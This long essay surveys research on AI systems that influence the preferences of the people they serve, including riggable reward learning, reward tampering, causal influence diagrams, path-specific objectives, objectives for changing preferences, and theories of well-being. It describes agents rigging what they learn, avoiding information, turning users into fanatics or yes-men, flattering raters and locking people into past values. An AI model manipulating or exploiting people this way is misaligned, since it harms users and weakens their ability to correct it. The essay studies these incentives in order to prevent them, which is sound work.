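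A third recommender, which knew only what viewers enjoyed, at first did them less harm than the other point-seeking systems, but it did more harm as it discovered their weaknesses. The simulated viewers' preferences never changed, so this is exploitation rather than preference manipulation, though knowledge of their weaknesses would be useful for both.

### Learning that the learner can rig

Hibbard's first system finishes learning before the second one acts. In many other designs, the agent pursues a goal while still learning what that goal is, so it can gain by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and will adopt whatever goal the first answer gives. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor a reward of 1, because the banker's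 goal is easier to achieve.

A learning process, in their sense, takes the full history of the agent's actions and observations and gives a probability to each candidate reward function. Since the agent's own actions are part of the history, they can affect the result. Whether they do depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Goal if the child asks the mother | Goal if the child asks the father | Type of learning |
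|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with even odds of banker or doctor | Even odds | Even odds | Uninfluenceable |
| Whatever each one's own coin toss decides | Even odds | Even odds | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother banker, the father doctor, for certain | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

Learning is riggable if the agent's choice of actions changes the reward function it can expect to end up with, averaged over the possibilities. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. In symbols, uninfluenceable learning has the form

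P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | history)

where R is a reward function and the sum runs over all the possible worlds. The agent's actions can tell it which world it is in, but in any given world the probability of each R is already settled.

When the parents are certain to disagree, a child who maximises reward asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. The child already knew both answers, so asking teaches the child nothing, and choosing whom to ask is in effect choosing a goal. Alice's assistant could do the same by choosing when to ask her. Suppose it must find out whether she cares more about health or comfort, and it knows that she says "health" after breakfast and "comfort" late at night. If comfort is easier to provide, the assistant will ask at night. Her answer will be sincere, and the assistant won't have lied to her or changed anything about her.

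With the coin-toss parents, the child can't shift the odds. But when the parents' answers differ, the child's choice still determines the goal, rather than a fact about the world that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show how much damage this can do. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the pieces. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it will then be rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

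They prove that all uninfluenceable learning is unriggable, and that the reverse holds in a weaker form. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, any unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. The equivalent process can have strange goals, though. In the coin-toss example, if both parents would say "banker", the goal becomes one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

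An agent whose learning is unriggable will never choose a course of action that is certain to turn out worse than some alternative by every reward function it might learn. If its learning is riggable, there is always a way to relabel the reward functions that would make it choose such a course. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. Asking the father would then score higher under both the banker reward function (10 against 9) and the doctor one (1 against 0). The child still asks the mother, because it prefers 9 points as a banker to 1 as a doctor.

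Riggable learning can also make an agent avoid finding things out. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, the agent moves around a small grid, where it can walk to a parent, some money or a stethoscope, and it loses 0.1 points a turn. Even if the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", it does best by its own calculation if it doesn't ask. Until it asks, it gives the two careers equal weight, so it goes straight to the money for a nominal 4.9 points, although it earns −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a more drastic version, in which a system predicts that more training data would lower its rating of the outcomes it currently favours, and removes the part of itself that learns.

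Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence those people. Developers who want to rule out rigging therefore can't rely on people to correct the learning as it goes along. They have to settle much of it in advance, when they are least likely to get it right.

### Fanatics and yes-men

Armstrong's essay *Optimisation in manipulating humans* discusses whether developers could at least detect the problem. It describes a hypothetical AI that will maximise any goal a person agrees to. If the AI can change people, it has an incentive to make them agree to the goal it can score highest on, and might turn them into what the essay calls engineered fanatics.

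The proposed test is to rescale the goals. If banking is worth 10 and medicine 1, the AI would score highest if everyone were fanatical about banking. If developers multiplied the score for medicine by a hundred, the AI would score highest if everyone were fanatical about medicine instead. Rescaling would not affect what people ended up wanting if the AI had no influence over their values, so developers could treat it as a warning sign if people's final values depended heavily on details such as scale.

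However, the AI could also turn people into yes-men who agree to whatever it suggests. Yes-men are useful to the AI whether banking or medicine scores higher, so rescaling the goals makes no difference and the test does not detect the manipulation. It would also be harder to correct yes-men than fanatics by asking them what they want, because a yes-man's answer would depend on who was asking.

### Drawing the incentive

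Causal influence diagrams offer a way of looking for these incentives before anyone builds the system. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use one to analyse a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. The method goes as follows:

1. Draw a square for the decision, which is what posts to show.
2. Draw a diamond for what the system maximises, which is clicks.
3. Draw a circle for everything else that matters: the user's original opinions, the system's model of them, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts.
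4. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. An arrow into the square shows what the system knows when it decides.
5. Look for a chain of arrows that runs from the square, through a circle, to the diamond.

Here the posts influence users' opinions, which in turn affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to influence opinions to get clicks. For example, emotional users may be easier to predict, in which case the system could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. Users' original opinions also affect clicks, but the posts don't affect those opinions, so the system has no incentive to control them.

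The incentive that such a chain makes possible is called an *instrumental control incentive*. One can test for it by calculating the expected number of clicks under the best decision, then recalculating it with the user's later opinions replaced by those that some other decision would have produced and everything else unchanged. If the expected number of clicks changes, the incentive exists. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows for such an incentive on a variable exactly when a chain runs through that variable. A chain doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because the arrows might carry no effect in practice, and it doesn't show how strong the incentive is. But without a chain there is no incentive, however capable the system is.

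That makes it possible to remove an incentive by design. In the recommender, the developers could train a separate model to predict what the *original* user would click on, and reward the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The user's opinions would still change, but the changes would no longer affect the score. The system would still be rewarded for showing people things they like. This works only if the predictions are about the original user. If the developers trained the model on people who had already read hundreds of the system's posts, its predictions would include the effects they wanted to exclude.

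### Ways to cut the path

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies these diagrams to several designs. Its running example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent visits them, but the agent can also change the reward function directly by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent uses these tiles to make both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects everything.

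A simple remedy is to have the agent evaluate its plans by its *current* reward function, so that it gains nothing from later having one that is easier to satisfy. Its behavior then depends on whether it considers how a changed reward function would change its later actions. If it does, it will avoid the user so it can keep collecting rocks. If it instead plans as if it would always have its current reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user or to seek one out. In the example, it passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

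Hibbard's periodic updating is a design of this kind, with people's values in place of the tiles. Taken literally, his equations describe an agent that does not foresee the updates, because they assume that all later actions will be the best ones according to the present utility function. An agent that did foresee them would have reason to stop people's values from changing, which would be a form of lock-in.

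But the remedy works less well for people than for tiles. The proof assumes that the reward function is private to the agent, so that it affects the world only through what the agent does. Human preferences break this assumption because people act on them. An assistant that scores every plan by Alice's present wish to be healthy can still gain by changing her tastes. If she comes to love vegetables, she will eat more of them, and her present self would approve of the result. She might be grateful for that change, but the same reasoning would also support making her terrified of sugar.

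Another approach is to make the learning uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. An agent that has to maximise whatever reward function someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't change that function, but one that has to maximise whatever will be there in an hour can write its own. If the instruction instead refers to what *would have been* in the envelope by then had nobody turned the agent on, the agent again can't change which function it has to maximise. It can still put in its own message, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there. For people's preferences, this means using the inaction baseline, which is how their preferences would have developed without the system.

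On the grid with the parents, Armstrong and colleagues defined the correct goal as the one the agent would have learned by going straight to the mother. An agent with this goal that knew she would say "banker" walked directly to the money and scored 9.9. The ordinary agent also knew her answer but had to visit her first, and scored 9.5.

The reward-tampering analysis also considers agents that treat the intended reward function as a hidden fact and people's behaviour as evidence about it, much as in Russell's proposal. Such an agent has no reason to distort the evidence, provided it understands how people's behaviour relates to what they want. The designers have to supply that understanding, because the agent can't check its assumptions against a reward function it never observes. Designers often assume that people choose roughly rationally, which is a poor description of someone the agent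 has already manipulated. The analysis also assumes a single fixed task, but a person whose values change over twenty years may have no single set of preferences to discover.

Both kinds of uninfluenceable learning leave the agent with an incentive to get more information. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user. An agent that relies on the inaction baseline can also ignore real corrections if people would not have made them had the agent done nothing. For example, if Alice changes her mind about her diet after a good conversation with the assistant, the assistant disregards her new view.

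*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) takes a more general approach. It defines part of the world as *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's preferences are a good example, since it is hard to specify which ones a recommender should encourage. The designers remove the agent's incentive to control the delicate part instead of trying to score it correctly.

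Let a be an action the agent is considering, ā a default action, and Z(a) the delicate part of the world after action a. An ordinary agent chooses a to maximise the expected value of

U( a, Z(a) )

and a path-specific objective replaces this with

U( a, Z(ā) )

The agent gets credit for everything its action achieves, except what it achieves through the delicate part. Designers can estimate Z(ā) by simulating a policy they trust, assuming some natural rate of change, or using the present state.

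Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but someone is standing in the way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and gets 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, which makes it worthless, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It neither tries to preserve the delicate part of the world nor ignores changes in it. By the same logic, if a friend gets Alice interested in running, her assistant can start suggesting routes, whereas Hibbard's agent would keep judging them by Alice's old preferences.

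This method lowers the agent's score, as intended, because the reward function was never the only thing that mattered. The practical difficulties are more serious. Developers can't measure these effects by experiment beyond a single step, so they need a simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect. They also have to observe people's preferences at least partly, and decide which parts of the world are delicate, which is a moral question.

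### Influence without an incentive

Removing the incentive to change people's preferences doesn't stop a system from changing them. *Agent Incentives* explicitly excludes side effects from its definition, so every optimal policy might change a variable in the same way without any incentive to do so. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects the diagrams to intention, and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Cutting that path therefore rules out only intentional changes to people's preferences.

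Farquhar and colleagues found such a change in a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. An accurate one causes more because it keeps showing people the topics they already like, which in this simulation strengthens their tastes.

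Path-specific objectives are safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and meet influences from many directions. Someone who gets most of their news from one recommender has fewer such influences to steady them. Farquhar and colleagues also note that if the content someone finds most interesting would also radicalise them, a system that selects only for interest will radicalise them without having any incentive to. A single example like this can show that people's beliefs are unstable, but proving that they are stable is much harder.

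## Which preferences should count when preferences change

Every remedy for the influence incentive also determines, usually implicitly, which of a person's possible preferences the system will serve. Hibbard's corrected formula fixes preferences at the start, so it evaluates everything that happens afterwards by the preferences Alice had when she asked for help with her diet. A system that relies on the inaction baseline serves the preferences she would have had without an assistant. Carroll and colleagues, who invented the Alice example, built a model in which preferences can change and used it to examine eight objectives that a designer might find reasonable. They found that each goes wrong in at least one simple case.

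### A reward function that can change

The standard model of a machine making decisions is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function that scores every step. The machine looks for the policy (a rule for choosing an action in any situation) with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them and call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

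M = ⟨ S, Θ, A, T, R_θ ⟩

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. Each θ in the set Θ is a state of mind, which covers anything that affects how the person rates what the system does. R_θ is the reward function the person has in that state of mind. The transition rule T covers the person as well as the world:

T( s′, θ′ | s, θ, a )

The transition function gives the probability that action a, taken in state s with the person in state of mind θ, leads to state s′ and state of mind θ′. Any R_θ can score any step, including steps at which the person is in a different state of mind. This is necessary to represent people's current opinions about how others should treat them later if they change.

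In the main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. One exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, and a step without any turns him back. The scores are:

| Scored by | System shows Bob conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −100 | +10 |
| Bob's preferences once converted | +100 | −100 |

His original preferences imply that the system should never show him this material, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist and would welcome it, while his converted preferences imply that it should always show it. The situation is therefore *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to choose an objective, which in this model is a function that scores the whole history of actions and states of mind.

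Carroll and colleagues measure influence against the inaction baseline. A policy π influences the person if

P( θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π ) ≠ P( θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | do nothing )

A system influences a person if the person's states of mind are likely to develop differently than they would if the system always did nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person. Unlike the definition in *Agent Incentives*, this one counts side effects.

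### Scoring each moment by the person who lives it

The most natural objective is probably *real-time reward*, which scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step:

U = Σ R_θₜ ( sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁ )

It seems right to judge each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement come close to optimising for this, because each click comes from the user as they are when they click.

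Bob's first exposure scores −100, because he is still his original self when it happens. Every later one scores +100.

| Steps the system plans for | Total if it does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third step on, it pays to convert him.

A defender of real-time reward could say that if these numbers are right, Bob is better off converted. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes a person's scores at different times can be added up and that different versions of the person score on the same scale, both of which are contested. Letting the original Bob's objection grow with the length of the plan, so that it always outweighs what comes later, would lead to endless escalation, because the converted Bob could raise his scores in response.

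They also give a case where maximizing real-time reward goes against what every version of the person prefers. Suppose a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and once influenced scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions would rather the system did nothing. Over three steps, leaving the person alone yields 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping yields 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore influences them, because the influenced person gives both actions higher scores. One could argue that a person who likes everything more is better off, but the system would then be acting on a theory of what is good for people rather than on any preference they have about its behaviour.

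### Serving the first preferences

*Initial reward* scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start. A system using it would leave the original Bob alone. Developers may already be using something like it when they learn a reward function from people's feedback and then train a system to maximise that function over long interactions.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, however, the best policy is to keep him one. If he loses interest by chance, the system will convert him again, against what he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The term comes from discussions of whole societies, but they use it for one person whom a system unnaturally keeps in a particular state of mind. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a client called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot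 keeps encouraging those patterns, which he would otherwise have come to question. Asking Charlie again every few months might not help, because by then he may sincerely want the chatbot to continue.

The contrast with real-time reward is clearest in a cooperative cooking game, where a robot helps a human player fill orders. The player enjoys some jobs more than others, and doing a job makes them like it more. Suppose they at first care only about delivering plates. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes handling onions has more to enjoy. A robot with real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until the player gives up and comes to like handling onions. A robot with initial reward has an incentive to stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot, in case they start to like it.

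Serving someone's initial preferences can also change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues it. If his AI assistant pushes him into it, he finds that he hates the life and scores it at −10 per step. A system that maximizes initial reward will still push him into it and keep encouraging him, because every step as a poet satisfies his original ambition. The −10 doesn't count in this objective, so nothing in it limits how miserable he can become.

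Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as undesirable, though they say readers may disagree with such labels. Derek's case is harder than Bob's because Derek allowed for unhappiness when he formed his ambition, and people sometimes admire those who suffer for their art. But few would want an assistant to hold them for life to an ambition they had tried and come to hate.

In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. A system that maximizes initial reward frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but he is anxious and still misses his target, and he now scores his days at −5 instead of −1.

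### How far ahead the system plans

Bob is safe from a system with real-time reward that plans only two steps ahead. This suggests keeping the planning horizon, the number of steps the system takes into account, as short as possible. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to support the idea. It covers finite situations without chance, where the person has two possible reward functions and a change from the first to the second is permanent. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average score per step, judged in real time, when a system follows policy π from state s with the person in state of mind θ. The person begins in θ₀ and state s₀, and the change leads to θ₁ and state s₁. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

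r̄( π, s₁, θ₁ ) − max r̄( π₀, s₀, θ₀ ) > ε

where the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never causes the change. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

This is because the change takes a fixed number of steps and causes a fixed loss, while its advantage grows by more than ε per step on average. A system that plans far enough ahead will therefore recover the loss, however large it is. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he can change back, but the arithmetic is similar. If his first exposure scored −1,000,000 instead of −100, converting him would still give a higher total score after about 11,000 steps.

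A short planning horizon does not prevent a system from influencing users in harmful ways, as clickbait shows. A trusting reader scores a misleading headline higher than real news, but is then disillusioned and gives lower scores afterward. A system that optimizes only for the next score shows clickbait to anyone who still trusts it, while one that plans further ahead accounts for the later drop and shows them news. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn, though, that a recommender with a longer horizon could stop showing clickbait but learn to make its users addicted, which takes more steps to raise scores.

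There may be no single horizon beyond which influence becomes, or stops being, the best policy. In one constructed case, leaving a person alone yields 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then yields 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. A recommender might pick whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, choosing one video at a time with no explicit planning. But if its developers repeatedly retrain its predictions on the results of its own choices, and the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the same behaviour as a system that plans for the whole session. How far ahead it effectively plans depends more on the period its objective covers than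 on how it makes each choice.

### The remaining objectives

*Final reward* scores the whole history by the preferences the person ends up with, on the assumption that people judge better in hindsight. It gives a system even more reason to influence people than real-time reward does, because it ignores their original preferences. Exposing Bob once scores 100 by his converted preferences, while leaving him alone scores 10. Training language models on human ratings usually resembles this objective if each word the model produces is a step, because raters score a reply after reading it. The model may then learn to win them over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

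Under final reward, the best policy in Derek's case is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop encouraging him. Presumably, his ambition then returns in time for him to score the years he hated by his ambitious preferences.

*Natural shifts reward* scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point under the inaction baseline. This lets preferences develop, so it avoids the simplest kind of lock-in. But Derek would have kept his ambition if left undisturbed, so the system still pushes him into poetry. A reader who had never seen clickbait would still trust the headlines, so the system scores clickbait by that hypothetical reader's preferences and keeps showing it to the actual reader, who has stopped believing any of it.

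*Constrained real-time reward* allows only policies under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system, and picks the one with the highest real-time reward. By definition, this rules out any influence on preferences, including that of a tutor who gets a pupil interested in history.

*Myopic reward* scores only the next step, using the person's present preferences. *Privileged reward* uses one set of preferences that the designers consider correct, perhaps those the person would have after ideal reflection. Privileged reward is fine if the designers choose well, but the objective doesn't help them choose. As Derek shows, serving one fixed set of preferences can also lead a person away from those preferences.

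Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective, *ParetoUD*, themselves. It gives every version of the person a veto. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if, for every θ the person could reach,

EU_θ( π ) ≥ EU_θ( do nothing )

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the preferences of that version. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Take Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook would rather have become a cook and the teacher a teacher, but both of them, and the undecided Taylor, think that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. It never has to compare one version's scores with another's, which avoids the assumption that caused trouble for real-time reward.

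The table gives the behaviour that scores best under each objective. Bob starts out with his original preferences, and the reader starts out trusting.

| Objective | Whose preferences score a step | Bob | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | News |
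| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Those they would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait until the reader is disillusioned |
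| Privileged | A version the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version's, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Two rows, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, look good in all three cases. But both select the option that Carroll and colleagues count as doing nothing each time, so a system that always did nothing would have the same record.

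### Is there really no good answer?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are so cautious that they often allow only inaction. They think designers will have to choose between adding value only where nobody could object and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable.

Their own results suggest that the cautious option is less safe than this implies. For the man who drinks too little water, ParetoUD permits frightening him into drinking more. Every version of him, including the frightened ones, would rather he drank two units than one, and each takes its own level of anxiety as given when judging the plan. No version vetoes it, so the value of his days still falls from −1 to −5. Giving each version of a person a veto offers little protection when the harm comes from changing one version into another.

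The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in a real product or rule out a ninth objective that does better. Carroll and colleagues have a more general argument against finding such an objective. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and peace and quiet at +10. Once she is energised, she scores nudges at +100 and their absence at −100. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, including the numbers. Someone might think the system should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, but no single formula that uses only what is in the model can give both results.

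The obvious reply is that the model leaves out relevant facts. Diana presumably installed the trainer herself, for instance, whereas Bob never asked anyone to change his opinions. Carroll and colleagues accept that a full enough description would distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that anyone could write one for every situation a general-purpose assistant might meet. They seem right in practice, but the problem is then one of missing information, and some of it may be fairly easy to get, since people can often say in advance which changes to themselves they would welcome.

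The model cannot directly express such meta-preferences, and Carroll and colleagues list this among its limitations. They suggest letting a reward function score the change from one reward function to another. The original Bob could then give his own conversion a low score, and the tired Diana might give a high score to becoming energised even though she dislikes being nudged. But the converted Bob has meta-preferences too, so the designers would still have to decide whose should count.

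The inaction baseline is another weakness that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Doing nothing is easy to define for an assistant that could stay silent, but a recommender has to put something at the top of the page. In the clickbait example, they treat ordinary news as the default because a site that ranks posts by upvotes would probably show it, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. The choice matters a great deal, because if clickbait were the default, constrained real-time reward would require the system to leave its readers as disillusioned as clickbait would have made them. Carroll and colleagues advise extra caution wherever inaction is hard to define, as it is for most of the systems people use every day.

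They also assume that the system knows every reward function a person might come to have and how each action would change that person's reward function, which no real system does. They say the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge of what people would say they want. Still, they think it may be possible to build assistants whose compromises are acceptable even if none is optimal, since people manage to help friends who change their minds without a theory of whose preferences count.

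### Averaging, limits and noise

One option missing from the eight is a compromise between versions of the person. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that someone whose values will change should decide by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step forward but ask where the weights would come from. In Bob's case, the system's choice depends on them. If both versions of Bob score every step and count equally, showing him conspiracy theories averages 0 and doing nothing averages −45, so the system converts him. It leaves him alone only if the converted Bob has less than about 35 per cent of the weight. Carroll and colleagues also suspect that averaging counts some preferences twice, since the original Bob's scores may already reflect how much he cares about a future as a happy conspiracy theorist.

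*Constructive Alignment* replies to them more directly. It agrees that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and concludes that no objective can do better without further assumptions about which changes are improvements. It proposes maximising an estimate of the person's well-being within several limits, including the caps on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences. Those caps can be measured against a baseline other than inaction, such as what a human tutor would have done in the case of an educational system.

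Another limit forbids a system to make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, this rules out Bob's case but not Diana's, because a nudge to exercise needn't mislead anyone. It doesn't rule out Derek's case, because he had no false beliefs about poetry. A third limit requires that the person, looking back at the end, doesn't regret what happened. Bob, once converted, would easily pass that test, so it is useful only in combination with the others. *Constructive Alignment* calls these limits meta-preferences, although the designers set them, and it doesn't specify any of the thresholds. It also concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

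All this assumes that a system can recognise a change of preference. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often on pairs that involved more trade-offs.

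Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning and consider fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Others' answers appeared to vary at random, perhaps because of tiredness or inattention. A system should probably follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue, but Keswani and colleagues found that choices alone are not enough to distinguish the two. They therefore ask whether AI should align with the earlier preference, the later one or neither. Their results also complicate the inaction baseline, because people's answers changed even though no AI was trying to influence them. A developer who wanted to detect a system's influence on moral judgements like these would have to separate it from considerable ordinary variation.

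### How an assistant can hold someone in the past

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study lock-in without assuming that the assistant maximises anything. Their model of one user and one assistant tracks the user's values, the assistant's estimate of those values, and the values that would best suit the user's circumstances. The assistant updates its estimate at rate λ. Because the assistant talks and acts in line with this estimate, it pulls the user's values back towards the estimate with strength α. Experience pulls them towards the best-suited values with strength w.

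If circumstances drift at a steady speed v, the user's values end up trailing behind by

v ( α + λ ) / ( λ w )

Without an assistant, the lag would be v / w, so the assistant multiplies it by 1 + α/λ. With the default settings of 0.1 for both α and λ, the user falls twice as far behind. The gap between the user and the assistant's picture of them settles at v / λ, however strong the pull is. To the user, the assistant seems to understand them as well as ever, so they have no reason to stop using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In a simulation with a sudden, extreme change in circumstances, users under a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those under a strong pull (α = 0.5) remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

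The model assumes that assistants pull people towards the past, so it can't show that real assistants do. It also assumes that some set of values suits the times best and that people lose out by lagging behind it. Tomašev and colleagues say they don't mean this as an ethical claim, and note that resisting a change in society can be a moral duty. The model is most useful for showing that an assistant could lock someone into their past values just by faithfully following a slightly outdated picture of them.

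They propose that assistants update that picture faster, which shortens the lag in the formula. This works in their model because the assistant, unlike a system that maximises real-time reward, gains nothing from the user having particular values.

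## Whether satisfying an implanted preference is good for a person

Whether Bob is better off as a contented conspiracy theorist depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being. The eight objectives differ over whose preferences a system should serve, and they leave open whether serving them does the person any good. Three invented cases make the theories easier to compare:

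- Vera runs a bakery and sings in a choir. A machine rewires her so that all she wants is to lie still, and she lies still, delighted, for forty years.
- Idris was a climber until an accident left him unable to walk. After two hard years he no longer wants to climb. He coaches a youth team and likes his life.
- Ruth was an ambitious lawyer. She visited a convent out of curiosity, kept going back, and is now a nun who wants silence and prayer and has no interest in her old career.

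Vera, Idris and Ruth all have what they now want, but they used to want something else. Most people would probably say that something has gone badly wrong for Vera, that Idris has done well to adjust, and that they would need to know more about Ruth. A theory of well-being should either explain these differences in judgment or give a reason for ignoring them.

### The addict with an endless supply

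In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorts theories of well-being into three kinds. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

The case for rewiring people usually relies on a desire-fulfilment theory. These theories are attractive partly because they can explain harms that nobody feels. A man who badly wants his friends not to deceive him is worse off if they do, even if he never finds out. But Parfit rejects the simplest version, which counts every desire. He imagines meeting a stranger with a deadly disease, strongly wanting the stranger to recover, and never hearing of them again. The stranger's recovery would not benefit him. He therefore considers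 a version that counts only desires about one's own life. That version still counts Vera's wish to lie still, because it is about her own life.

Parfit's next example is closer to hers. He offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and you will always have a supply. You will always regret your addiction and wish to be free of it, but much less strongly than you will want each injection. Suppose each day's satisfied craving counts for 10 and your frustrated wish counts for −2. A theory that adds up satisfied and frustrated desires, which Parfit calls *summative*, implies that he has improved your life by 8 points a day, which he finds implausible.

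Parfit shows that ignoring every desire a person would prefer not to have excludes too much. Someone in agony intensely wants it to stop and would much rather not have that desire, so a theory that ignored this desire would imply that the agony isn't bad for them. He prefers to count only *global* preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict's global preference is not to be addicted, so the morning cravings don't count.

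Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* defends judging how well a life goes by adding up the person's satisfied desires. He doubts that anyone could strongly want a drug injection, know they were getting it, go on wanting it throughout, and feel no pleasure. If the injections are pleasant, the "addict" resembles someone who craves coffee every morning and always gets it. The remaining wish to be free of the drug is then like the guilt someone feels about an innocent pleasure because of a strict upbringing.

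That seems a fair reply about the drug, but Parfit stipulates that the addict spends the rest of each day as before, whereas Vera has lost the rest of hers. Adding up satisfied desires still implies that she is better off if her new desire is strong enough, and it treats Idris and Ruth in the same way.

Global preferences don't reliably protect Vera either. Parfit's addict regrets the addiction, but a capable machine would remove the regret, just as the village system could remove people's objection to being altered. Vera would then have a global preference for baking before the change and for lying still after it. Parfit discusses a milder conflict, in which he would be glad to have stayed at home with *King Lear* if he did that, and glad to have gone to a party if he did that instead. He thinks the better evening is the one he would be gladder to have had. By that rule, the machine benefits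 Vera if it makes her gladder to lie still than she ever was to bake.

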